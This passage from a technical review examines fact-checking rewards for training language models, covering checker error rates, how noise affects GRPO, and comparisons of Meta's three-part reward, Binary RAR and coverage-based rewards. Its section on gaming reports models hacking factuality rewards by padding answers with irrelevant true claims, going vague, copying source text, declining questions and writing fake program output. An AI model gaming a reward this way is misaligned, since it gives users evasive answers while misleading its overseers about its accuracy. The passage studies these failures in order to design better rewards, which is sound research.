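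The table therefore also gives each checker's F1 score for finding unsupported claims. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged claims that are unsupported) and recall (the share of unsupported claims that the checker flags). Both checkers read passages from Wikipedia. The second combines a small Llama model with a test based on word probabilities.

| System that wrote the biographies | Accuracy found by people | ChatGPT checker: accuracy / F1 | Llama checker: accuracy / F1 |
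|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 47.6% / 87.5% | 41.1% / 83.2% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 65.1% / 80.2% | 58.7% / 70.5% |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 72.3% / 65.8% | 61.6% / 53.3% |

The ChatGPT checker tends to accept false claims, so its overall scores are too high. The Llama checker makes more mistakes on single claims, but they largely cancel out in the overall scores for the first two systems. This is good enough for a benchmark that ranks whole systems, but a reward is used to compare a few answers to the same prompt, so it depends much more on each verdict being right.

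Both F1 scores fall as the biographies become more accurate, because a larger share of the flags are on true claims when there are fewer false ones to find. Suppose a checker flags 90% of false claims and 5% of true ones. About 8% of its flags are mistaken when 40% of all claims are false, compared with about 51% when only 5% are false. Late in a successful training run, most penalties could therefore fall on true claims.

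When the ChatGPT checker and the freelancers disagreed, the freelancers were usually right. Min and colleagues examined 30 of these disagreements and found only one in which the human label was wrong. In 21 of them, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence about the claim, so poor retrieval caused more of the disagreements than misreading did.

SAFE's developers at Google DeepMind reached the opposite conclusion about who was right. SAFE agreed with the same freelancers' labels on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The developers rechecked 100 of the disagreements and found SAFE right in 76 and the freelancers in 19. If both were right wherever they agreed, SAFE was wrong on about 7% of the claims and the freelancers on about 23%. Part of the difference arises because the freelancers used only Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) also object in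 *VERISCORE* that the developers tested SAFE only on biographies, which are unusually easy to check.

For VeriScore, Song and colleagues had three annotators judge 320 claims from eight kinds of text, using the search results that the checker would see. All three judged the same 50 claims and agreed on 82% of them. Of the four language models tested as checkers, GPT-4o came closest to the human verdicts. The annotators found 176 of the 320 claims supported and 9 contradicted, while the search results were inconclusive for the other 135. VeriScore counts both the contradicted and the inconclusive claims as unsupported, so a reward built on it mostly penalises missing evidence rather than proven falsehood. A reward that penalises only contradictions, like the one in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, would have penalised only the 9 contradicted claims.

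Newer models still make many mistakes on harder material. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 1,913 claims from language models' answers to questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. Three professional annotators checked the claims, and the models had to label each one as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. When given the web page that the annotators had relied on, Claude Sonnet 5 was right 75% of the time and GPT-5.1 74%. Sonnet 5 did worse on the claims that mattered most, those that directly answered the question (67%), than on supplementary ones (77%).

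The other four models had 8 to 12 billion parameters, a size many training runs use to save money. They nearly matched the commercial models when they were given only the deciding passage, but fell behind when they had to find it among up to ten pages. They also did much worse when the prompt included the question and the full answer around the claim. With that context, one model labelled 93% of claims as supported, up from 54%, apparently because it treated the rest of the answer as evidence.

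### How far people agree with each other

Min and colleagues had a second freelancer check a tenth of their biographies, and the two freelancers agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims, depending on the system that wrote them. About a fifth of the disagreements came from plain mistakes, and most of the others concerned claims open to interpretation.

Experts agree less on harder subjects. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two experts judged whether medical reviews supported 129 claims and gave the same verdict on 69% of them. Even an ideal checker could match these two experts only about 85% of the time on average, because it can't agree with both when they differ. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI-written news reports, found agreement of 0.39 among its experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They differed mainly over how strictly to read a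 claim, such as the claim that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit.

Labels in published data sets may also be wrong. For *VISTA* (2025), a method for checking conversations, new annotators disagreed with the original labels in 26% of turns. Some of these disagreements reflect a change in the labelling scheme, which now separates opinions and abstentions from unsupported claims, rather than errors in the original labels.

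People can also make more mistakes than programs. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), language models with search tools matched the reference labels for pairs of long factual answers more often than human annotators did. Time limits, fatigue or a tendency to overlook errors in assertive answers could explain this. But an automatic judge's accuracy can depend heavily on its prompt. In the same experiments, GPT-4o without a search tool agreed with the labels 63% of the time when given a simple prompt and 78% when given a more elaborate one.

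### Detectors trained on human-marked text

A designer can train a detector on text in which people have marked the hallucinations, instead of prompting a general model. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HARPO*, trained Qwen3-4B on RAGTruth, a collection of model-written texts in which annotators marked each passage that the source document didn't support. The detector earned more reward when it classified a text correctly, and more again when it found the same passages as the annotators.

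On RAGTruth's test set, the detector had a precision of 85.9%, a recall of 71.6% and an F1 of 78.1%. GPT-4o, which was given instructions but no such training, had a precision of 55.7%, a recall of 93.0% and an F1 of 69.6%. GPT-4o caught more hallucinations, but about 44% of the texts it flagged contained none.

Yu and colleagues then used the detector as a reward. A text with no flagged passage earns 1 plus a score for writing quality. Any other text loses reward in proportion to the share flagged and earns no writing score. After training, the share of Qwen3-4B's summaries that the detector flagged fell from 7.3% to 1.1%, and the model's creative writing score rose from 17.0% to 27.5%. Rewarding only the absence of hallucinations lowered the flagged share to 0.7% but cut the writing score to 9.7%. When only writing quality was rewarded, the writing score rose to 43.4% and the flagged share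 to 24.3%.

No one had to judge the new summaries, but the detector was trained on human labels of what counts as a hallucination. The reward model in RLHF is also trained on human labels, except that its annotators choose the answer they prefer instead of marking unsupported text.

### What errors do to the training signal

Suppose a checker flags wrong answers with probability s and right ones with probability f, and an answer earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it doesn't. The average difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer is

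(1 − f) − (1 − s) = s − f

A checker's gap is the share of hallucinations it catches (s) minus the share of hallucination-free texts it wrongly flags (f). A perfect checker has a gap of 1. If the gap is zero, the reward carries no information, and if it is negative, the reward favours wrong answers. Assuming about 35% of the texts in the RAGTruth test contain a hallucination, the HARPO detector has an f of about 0.06 and a gap of 0.65. GPT-4o misses fewer hallucinations, but its f is about 0.40, so its gap is only 0.53.

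Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived how this gap affects GRPO training when errors are random. The average advantage of a right answer over a wrong one is (s − f)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In their simplified model of training, any positive gap eventually leads to perfect accuracy, but more slowly than with a perfect checker. The chance of a wrong answer eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² with a perfect checker, where t is training time, but only 1/t if the checker rejects some right answers. When they added random errors to the tests used to train Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems, accuracy rose if the gap was positive and fell if it was negative.

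Errors do more damage in long answers if the reward is all-or-nothing. Suppose a checker wrongly flags 2% of true claims, and its errors are independent of each other. A fully correct answer with n claims then passes with probability 0.98ⁿ, which is 82% for 10 claims and 55% for 30. The gap between a fully correct answer and one with a single false claim shrinks too:

gap = (1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹ · (s − f)

With f = 0.02 and s = 0.8, it is 0.65 for 10 claims and 0.43 for 30.

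Factual precision avoids this multiplication but makes the penalty for each false claim smaller. In the 30-claim answer, one false claim lowers the expected score by 0.78/30, or about 0.026. Random flags on the true claims shift the score by about the same amount, so a single comparison often ranks the two answers wrongly.

Assuming that the checker's errors are independent simplifies the calculation but is unrealistic. If a search returns nothing useful about an obscure person, the checker may wrongly flag most of the claims in that person's biography. If errors cluster like this, more fully correct answers would pass than the formula predicts for the same average error rate, but the failures would keep affecting the same subjects.

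### Training with faulty checkers

Random errors do little harm in experiments. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write Python, using a group of rollouts for each prompt. When they inverted every test result in 20% of the groups, the trained model's score stayed within one percentage point of the 89.0% it reached with clean results, although the confidence interval includes a loss of up to 2.9 points. When they inverted 40% of the groups, the score dropped substantially.

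Inverting a group reverses the sign of every advantage in it, so if this happens with probability q, the average advantage is (1 − 2q) times the correct one. At 20%, the average advantage still has the correct sign, but only 60% of its correct size. Corrupting 10% of individual rollouts did more damage than inverting 10% of groups, with final scores of 86.3% and 88.3% respectively, although this comparison is based on few runs.

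Plesner and colleagues redrew these errors at random each time a prompt came up, so the model being trained did not encounter the same mistake consistently. When they replaced the tests with a language-model judge that predicted whether the code would pass, the errors were no longer random. The best score fell from 90.0% to 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and to 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one.

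*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic checker errors on sums with decimals. Random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. A checker that rejected every answer in English also caused only a delay, because Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese. Accepting wrong answers was worse. When the checker accepted any number close enough to the correct one, nearly every rollout earned the reward by about step 50, and accuracy stopped improving.

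A checker's initial error rate didn't determine how much it harmed training. When Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted wrong numbers, so that it lay only above or only below the correct one, the checker made fewer mistakes at first but the trained model was less accurate. A one-sided range rewards answers that are consistently too high or consistently too low. In another run, the checker accepted any output containing the word "python", and the model began writing fake program output with arbitrary numbers, which ended in almost complete failure. Using a correct checker at every tenth step rescued the runs that had stalled, but preventing the collapse in the "python" run required one at every second step.

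*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, found the same pattern. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger may stall learning or destroy what the model has learned. In one experiment cited in the review, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. By that standard, 75% accuracy on Japanese social-media claims would be too low, but the threshold probably differs between tasks. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

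The evidence on factuality is indirect, but a fact-checker's errors are more likely to be systematic than random. If its search never finds evidence about a minor novelist, the checker flags true claims about her in every rollout. Training then teaches the model to leave those facts out, or to decline the question if declining earns a higher reward. If the checker relies on a web page that contains a mistake, it passes every rollout that repeats the mistake. More training would make the model more likely to withhold the true claims and repeat the false one.

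### Cases that a checker cannot settle

Some errors would remain even if a checker read its sources perfectly. In Niwa and colleagues' data, 46% of the questions, such as whether Apple's Vision Pro headset has a Formula 1 app, have answers that can change over time, so the labels hold only for a given date. Telling the models that date changed the results significantly for three of the small models but not for GPT-5.1 or Sonnet 5. The designer of a reward has to decide whether the model should match today's web pages or those from the time of its training data.

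Sources can also be wrong or inconsistent. Wikipedia gave both 2008 and 2009 as the year the Australian politician Tim Fischer became ambassador to the Holy See, so a checker could pass or flag either date depending on which passage it retrieved. Min and colleagues judged such conflicts to be rare in biographies. Conflicts are probably more common in fast-moving news and disputed questions, where a single verdict of true or false also hides the disagreement between sources.

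For obscure subjects, the source may not contain the relevant facts. Min and colleagues took 30 claims about little-known people that Wikipedia didn't support, searched the rest of the web, and found that three were true, including one about a memoir by the campaigner Hibo Wardere. A wider search would confirm such claims, but it would also bring in less reliable pages.

True statements can also mislead. One biography in Min and colleagues' data calls the actor Chadwick Boseman a producer. He did produce one music video, but few readers would take "producer" to mean that. Another biography describes how Mary I of England lost her place in the line of succession but omits how she regained it and became queen. Checking claims one at a time can't detect such omissions. Factual precision also gives every claim the same weight, so a wrong answer to the user's question lowers the score no more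 than a wrong detail.

### Testing a model with the checker that trained it

Training against a checker removes errors that it catches, but testing with the same checker can't reveal the ones it misses. Suppose 20% of a model's claims are false, the checker catches four-fifths of them, and training removes three-quarters of the errors the checker can catch and none of the others. The measured error rate falls from 16% to 4%, while the true rate falls from 20% to 8%. The model has improved proportionally less than the test suggests, and the checker now misses half of the remaining errors.

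HARPO used the same detector to supply the reward and to measure hallucination rates, a problem Yu and colleagues acknowledge. The detector misses 39% of the RAGTruth summaries that contain hallucinations, so the fall in HARPO's measured rate from 7.3% to 1.1% doesn't establish how many false summaries remain. The checker that supplied Mask-DPO's training labels measured a rise of 28 percentage points in the share of correct sentences, whereas FActScore measured a rise of only 9 points in the share of correct facts in biographies. The two tests used different prompts, which may explain some of the difference, but the larger figure alone is not a safe estimate of the gain.

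Testing with a second checker helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a fast version of VeriScore run by one language model, then tested it with the original VeriScore, which uses other models. Average factual precision on six benchmarks rose from 45.0% to 68.1%. Because different models judged the test, it is less likely that the trained model merely learned one judge's quirks. But both versions follow the same procedure and take their evidence from Google Search, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. The researchers did not have people check the answers, because of the cost, and they acknowledge that the model may have learned the checker's quirks. Adding more judges may not help much either. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models made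 such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes.

The strongest remedy is to have people check a sample of claims. Tian and colleagues' human count confirmed most of the gain that FActScore had measured, which makes their result more credible than automatic scores alone would. People should check claims that passed as well as claims that the checker flagged, or they won't find the errors it misses. Niwa and colleagues paid three annotators a total of about $7.50 per claim, so a test of 500 claims would cost about $3,750.

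Human checks can also correct the training itself. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that the data from a training run are generally not enough to identify which wrong answers the checker accepts, because those answers earn the same reward as right ones. They propose auditing some of the outputs for correctness and using the results to adjust the training updates. In their experiments, including one with a language model, these partial audits reduced the accepted errors and raised the share of correct answers.

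## How models game a factuality reward, and which rewards resist it

Even a checker that labels every claim correctly can give a bad answer a high score, because it measures only whether the claims are true. A model can therefore hack the reward by saying less, adding true statements that don't answer the question, or replacing specific facts with generalities.

### Saying less, changing the subject and staying vague

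Rewards for precision or for fully supported answers favour brevity. *From Refuse to Richness* trained a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, rewarding it only when a judge found no unsupported sentence in its answer. The answers became much shorter within a few training steps, and the paper had to add a penalty for answers too short to judge.

Changing the subject is harder to spot, because the answer can stay long and detailed. In early experiments for *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen and colleagues at Meta asked a model "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he is an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. It left out his best-known work, defending John Lennon against deportation.

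This padding works whenever the reward depends on the share of true claims. Suppose a model makes three claims about Wildes and only one is right, so its factual precision is 33%. If it adds 17 true statements about immigration law, 18 of its 20 claims are right and its precision rises to 90%, but both errors remain. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, calls this "redundancy-induced dilution". The model's developers make the weight of the hallucination penalty depend on how well the answer does the medical task.

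*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* gives more examples, from a model trained with part of Meta's reward. When asked about a garden designer called Diego Suarez, the model produced a disclaimer that it had no information about him, followed by a description of what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 for factuality, where the maximum is just below 1. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the model switched to the opera singer Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67. Repetition can also raise the score, because the checker counted near-identical claims separately.

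A vague answer can stay on the subject and still say little. "Yo-Yo Ma was born in the twentieth century" is much less likely to be wrong than "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1955", but a claim checker counts each as one supported claim. Meta's published example of a good answer, about Bellevue Hospital in New York, is partly vague in this way. The trained model left out the founder's name and the founding date that the original model had invented, but it also wrote that "the institution has undergone significant transformations, adapting to the needs of the city", which is true of almost any old hospital.

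When the prompt includes a document, a model can also copy from it, since copied sentences pass a check against that document. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) treats this as reward hacking. It cites earlier research on AI search engines, in which more precise citations came with more copying and readers found the answers less useful. Its proposed method compares sentences instead of whole answers and never reinforces copied or empty sentences.

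### Meta's three-part reward

The Meta team first compared reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, using six sets of questions that call for long answers. DeepSeek-R1's factual precision averaged 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, averaged 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for Qwen-2.5-32B. Yet GPT-4o, judging overall quality, preferred DeepSeek-R1's answers to DeepSeek-V3's 55% of the time and QwQ's to Qwen's 68% of the time. A reward based on this kind of overall preference would therefore do little to correct the errors.

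The team suspects that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code neglects factuality, although this comparison can't establish the cause. Their remedy is to reward factuality directly, with extra terms to discourage short or irrelevant answers:

r = F/(T + 1) + λ · ln(1 + F) + μ · w

Here T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that web searches support, according to a version of VeriScore. The last term, w, is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

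The table shows what the first two terms give three possible answers.

| Supported claims | Ordinary precision | F/(T + 1) | With detail, λ = 0.01 | With detail, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 9 of 9 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.13 |
| 30 of 50 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.93 |

Ordinary precision gives the first two answers the same score. The team added 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which also gives them different scores. Another claim now raises the expected first term only if its chance of being right is above F/(T + 1). That threshold is 50% for the one-claim answer and 90% for the nine-claim answer. A detail weight of 0.1 lowers the second threshold to about 81%. This weight also gives the answer with 20 unsupported claims a higher score than a flawless answer with three claims, which scores 0.89.

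VeriScore originally took about two minutes to check one answer, which was too slow for this kind of training. The team cut the average to under five seconds by extracting claims from all sentences at once, running the searches in parallel and checking the claims in batches, although the language models that did the checking ran on 32 Nvidia H100 chips. Training used about 4,000 questions with four sampled answers each. Scoring those 16,000 answers one after another would take about 22 days at the old speed and 22 hours at the new one.

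The team first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own most accurate answers, then trained it by reinforcement learning with different weights. The next table gives averages over the six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
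| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model trained with the reward for precision and detail had the highest precision but the lowest win rate. The researchers found that general statements of little relevance had inflated both its precision and its number of supported claims, so anyone judging by those two measures alone would have chosen it. Rewarding relevance instead of detail lowered precision by 6.4 points and raised the win rate by 17.5 points.

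Rewarding precision alone didn't make the answers less detailed, even though it creates an incentive for brevity. This may be because the extra 1 in the denominator penalises very short answers. The team's main model has a detail weight of 0, so its reward is only smoothed precision plus relevance.

The team also trained a model with DPO, on pairs of answers that differed in precision but had similar lengths. It reached 67.8% precision but won only 37.8% of comparisons. DPO is most fairly compared with reinforcement learning on precision alone, because neither rewards relevance. The model trained that way scored 1.9 points higher than DPO on precision and 5.7 points higher on win rate. Most of the main model's win-rate advantage over DPO therefore comes from the relevance term.

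The relevance term is a weak safeguard in principle, because an irrelevant answer loses at most 0.1. In the Wildes example, padding raises the first term from 1/4 to 18/21, a gain of 0.61. A model that says it doesn't know who Wildes is makes no claims, so it scores 0 on the first two terms. The reward is therefore especially likely to encourage padding when the model knows little about the subject. Still, the term worked in Meta's experiment, even on biographies, where the main model won 59.8% of comparisons. One possible reason is that GRPO compares answers to the same question, so when their precision is similar, a difference of 0.1 can decide which ones training reinforces.

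*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* retrained the same Llama model with Meta's reward, first without the relevance term and then with the complete reward. Training lasted 400 steps, about 11% of the original training, and updated only a small set of added weights. Without the relevance term, precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on general instructions, compared with about 20 points on each in Meta's results. Adding the term made no measurable difference. Training this short can't refute Meta's result, but nobody has yet reproduced it independently.

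The same researchers found that answers with more irrelevant true claims earned a higher reward. But their short training didn't make such claims more common. The original model made about 1.4 per biography, and the model trained with the complete reward made about 1.1. So their results confirm that the reward favours padding, but the evidence that models learn to pad comes mainly from Meta's longer runs.

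### A reward that one contradiction cancels

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, by a different Chen and colleagues at the University of Washington, takes the opposite approach and gives no reward for detail or relevance. Its reward, Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward), is 0 if the retrieved web passages contradict anything in the answer and 1 otherwise. The verifier checks the whole answer at once instead of splitting it into claims, so the reward is two to four times as fast to compute as the VeriScore reward in the team's own setup.

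The table shows how different kinds of training affected Qwen3-8B. The long answers were biographies and descriptions of other real-world subjects. The short questions came from PopQA (factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions), and the model could reply "I don't know" to them. AlpacaEval measures overall quality by having a language model compare answers to general requests.

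| Training | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| DPO on factual precision | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| LLM judge of overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Binary RAR reduced hallucination the most, with almost no loss of general quality. Using an LLM judge as the reward made long answers less accurate. Correcting an error in one example answer raised the judge's score for it by only 0.1.

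Binary RAR made the biographies much shorter, mostly by removing errors. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so the number of wrong claims fell from about 21 to 5. The test was stricter than the reward because it counted a claim as wrong if no retrieved passage supported it, so it should have caught a model that had merely learned to invent things that no web page contradicts.

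On PopQA, the trained model declined to answer 55% of the questions. The Washington team's figures imply that correct answers fell from about 20% to 18% of all questions, while wrong answers fell from 71% to 27%. Only about one in twenty of the withheld answers would have been right. When the prompt required an answer, the model was as accurate as before, so the training hadn't erased the model's knowledge.

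The team also tested three other rewards to see which features of Binary RAR mattered. The first gave 1 if VeriScore found at least half of the claims supported, and 0 otherwise. The second was the share of claims that the evidence didn't contradict. The third had the same verifier rate the whole answer's factuality from 0 to 10. All three lowered the quality of the answers. The model exploited the second reward by writing true but less relevant statements, and the third by adopting styles that the verifier scored higher.

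Padding can still game a pass/fail reward if passing depends on the share of claims that are supported. An answer with 9 supported claims out of 20 fails a 50% threshold, but adding two true and irrelevant claims makes it 11 out of 22, which passes. Binary RAR gives 0 to any answer that contains a contradiction, however many true statements surround it, so adding claims can never raise the reward. A model can still game it by saying less, because one safe sentence gets the same reward as a detailed and accurate page.

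### What stops the model from refusing everything

Binary RAR gives a reward of 1 for declining to answer as well as for answering correctly, so the Washington team relies on the KL penalty to preserve correct answers. Under this penalty, the ideal policy is the starting model with each output's probability reweighted by exp(r/β), so two outputs with the same reward keep their original odds relative to each other. For example, suppose two starting models each answer a question wrongly 75% of the time. One is right 20% of the time and abstains 5%, while the other is right 5% and abstains 20%. Under the ideal policy, the first remains four times as likely to answer correctly as to abstain, and the second remains four times as likely to abstain as to answer correctly.

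| Correct / abstain / wrong | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% / 5% / 75% | 5% / 20% / 75% |
| Optimum with β = 1 | 38% / 10% / 52% | 10% / 38% / 52% |
| Optimum with β = 0.1 | 80% / 20% / 0% | 20% / 80% / 0% |

After training with the same reward, the first model is mostly correct and the second mostly declines to answer. The reward removes wrong answers, and the starting model determines what replaces them. This helps explain why the researchers began with a model that had already completed its general training and could both answer many questions and express uncertainty.

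The same calculation shows how strongly the reward can favour short answers. Suppose the starting model writes a 30-claim biography 95% of the time and a 3-claim one 5% of the time, and each claim independently has a 90% chance of passing the check. Only about 4% of the long biographies pass, compared with 73% of the short ones. If training keeps only the passing outputs, in their original proportions, nearly half of the biographies will be short.

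The formula is too optimistic about new questions, however. It assumes that training can raise the probability of each correct answer separately, even when the model can't tell which of its answers is correct. If the model can only choose between giving its usual answer and abstaining, and its answer has probability p of being right, the optimum becomes

odds of answering = starting odds × exp( (p − 1) / β )

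With β = 0.001, the value the team used for Qwen3-8B, this factor is exp(−100), or practically zero, for an answer with a 90% chance of being right. At the optimum, the model would therefore decline nearly every question it had any real doubt about. The trained model still answered 45% of the PopQA questions and got only 40% of those right, so training must have ended far from the optimum. The limited number of steps, about 2,000, and the rule of stopping when general abilities declined probably did more than the KL penalty to keep the model useful.

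The size of the penalty still mattered in the experiments. With a β of 0.001, Qwen3-4B gave very short, uninformative answers and scored lower on AlpacaEval. A β of 0.003 preserved its quality, so the researchers used that value. The larger Qwen3-8B kept its quality at 0.001, so the safe value seems to depend on the model.

*Copying Is Not Grounding* cites a 2024 result by Kwa and colleagues to warn that a KL penalty can't be relied on to prevent reward hacking. That result concerns rewards with heavy-tailed errors, where outputs occasionally score far higher than they should. It doesn't apply to Binary RAR, whose reward can never be more than 1 too high. The simpler risk with Binary RAR is that the model settles on short answers and refusals, which are easy to find and already earn the maximum reward.

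### Graded or all-or-nothing

The Washington team argues that partial credit gives a model more to exploit, because small changes in style or in how a program splits the text into claims can change the score. A graded score is also more affected by noise in the checker. If a search finds only irrelevant pages, VeriScore marks the claims as unsupported, whereas Binary RAR finds no contradiction in any rollout, so the question has no effect on training.

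The main argument for graded scores is that they distinguish between failures. An all-or-nothing reward gives 0 to a biography with one wrong date and to one with twenty invented facts. If 4% of long biographies pass the check, there is about a 72% chance that all eight rollouts for a prompt will fail, and GRPO then gets no training signal from them. *SEVA* (2026) describes this problem in a system that checks whether sources support claims, and solves it by giving partial credit for good verification work. Binary RAR has the problem less severely because it counts only contradictions as errors, so more answers pass, but an answer that is nearly right still gets 0.

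The Washington team compared Binary RAR with a VeriScore reward that, as described, has no relevance term. The Meta team had already found that such a reward lowers the quality of answers. The comparison shows that Binary RAR preserves quality better than a graded reward that ignores relevance, but not that it would beat Meta's combination of precision and relevance.

A later comparison found almost no difference between a graded VeriScore reward and Binary RAR. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained four models with each reward, as baselines for their own method. They scored the models on five sets of questions using VeriScore's F1, which combines precision with the number of supported claims.

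| Model | Before training | Graded VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The two rewards were within a point of each other on every model. Both raised Llama's score by about 6.5 points but barely improved the two smaller Qwen models, which is hard to reconcile with the Washington team's results. The Washington team's biography counts imply that Qwen3-8B's F1, with a target of 20 supported claims, rose from about 0.35 to 0.51, whereas Luo and colleagues found almost no change on biographies for the same model. Differences in training questions or training length might explain this. Luo and colleagues' measure also ignores relevance, so it can't show which reward led to more padding.

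Luo and colleagues' own method, which doesn't use reinforcement learning, raised the scores of all four models more than either reward did. They used VeriScore to check each step of a model's reasoning and labelled the step reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the answer to rely only on the reliable steps, and they trained the model to write both the labels and the more cautious answer. Llama's score rose to 71.8 and Qwen3-8B's to 69.1. They ran the two rewards only as baselines, so they had less reason to optimise them.

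*From Refuse to Richness* tests a different way to reward useful content. For each training question, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each listed the points that a good answer should cover, and a third model merged the lists. An answer's coverage score depends mainly on how many of the required points it includes. The researchers combined this score with an all-or-nothing check and with relevance:

r = 0.5 · (1 if fully supported, otherwise 0) + 0.4 · coverage + 0.1 · relevance

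The all-or-nothing check is stricter than Binary RAR's because a factual sentence fails if the evidence doesn't support it. For two small models, the table shows the share of answers with every sentence supported, the average coverage, and the number of factual sentences per answer.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B: supported / coverage / sentences | Llama-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs: supported / coverage / sentences |
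|---|---|---|
| None | 21% / 46% / 16.0 | 21% / 36% / 19.4 |
| Full support only | 41% / 33% / 11.7 | 51% / 16% / 8.6 |
| Full support, detail and relevance | 31% / 42% / 19.9 | 50% / 22% / 8.9 |
| Full support, coverage and relevance | 27% / 50% / 24.9 | 38% / 46% / 17.8 |
| Coverage only | 10% / 55% / 36.0 | 15% / 53% / 34.5 |

The strict check alone gave the highest share of fully supported answers but reduced coverage, by more than half for the Llama model. It also cut Qwen's win rate in creative writing from 21% to 11%. Adding general rewards for detail and relevance left coverage below its original level in both models. The mixture with specific points improved support, coverage and creative writing in both models, although support rose less than with the strict check alone.

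None of the rewards helped Qwen write biographies from memory. About 10% of its biographies were fully supported before training, and fewer than 1% were afterwards, whichever reward was used. Much of the improvement in the averages came from questions that supplied a document.

These experiments favour a mixed reward over full support alone, but they don't test Binary RAR's more lenient rule. No published study compares Binary RAR with a full-length run of Meta's complete reward. The evidence so far is clearer for including some direct measure of useful content than for either graded or all-or-nothing truth scores. A designer still has to choose how heavily to penalise an error. The mixed reward above gives 0.5 both to a refusal with no false statements and to an answer that covers every point and wins on relevance but contains one unsupported sentence.

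## Rewards read from the model's own internal signals

Checking claims against the web requires searches and calls to other models, and it fails when a search finds nothing useful. A reward can instead use signs of uncertainty in the model that made the claim. One sign is disagreement between its repeated answers to the same question. Tian and colleagues used this signal in the version of FactTune that needs no documents.

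Rewarding agreement directly can reinforce wrong answers. Suppose 70% of a model's rollouts give Yo-Yo Ma's birth year as 1955 and the other 30% give 1953. If each rollout's reward is the share of other rollouts that agree with it, those that give 1955 get a reward of about 0.7 and those that give 1953 get about 0.3. Training then makes the more common answer even more common, whether or not it is right. Tian and colleagues partly avoided this by measuring agreement in a fixed model.

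RLKF (reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback), a 2024 method, ranks answers for training using both the agreement between answers and a reading of the model's internal state. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews other early work, including an extra output that Anthropic used to predict whether a model could answer a question correctly.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete training method that uses rewards read from a model's internal signals. The researchers work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, and call the method reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR).

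### What activations can show that text does not

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. The simplest kind of probe reads a concept from these numbers by computing

P(claim is false) = σ( w · h + b )

where h is the list of activations, σ is the logistic function, and w and b are weights learned from labelled examples. A probe this small can't store facts about thousands of people and places. It works only if the model's activations already differ between true and false claims.

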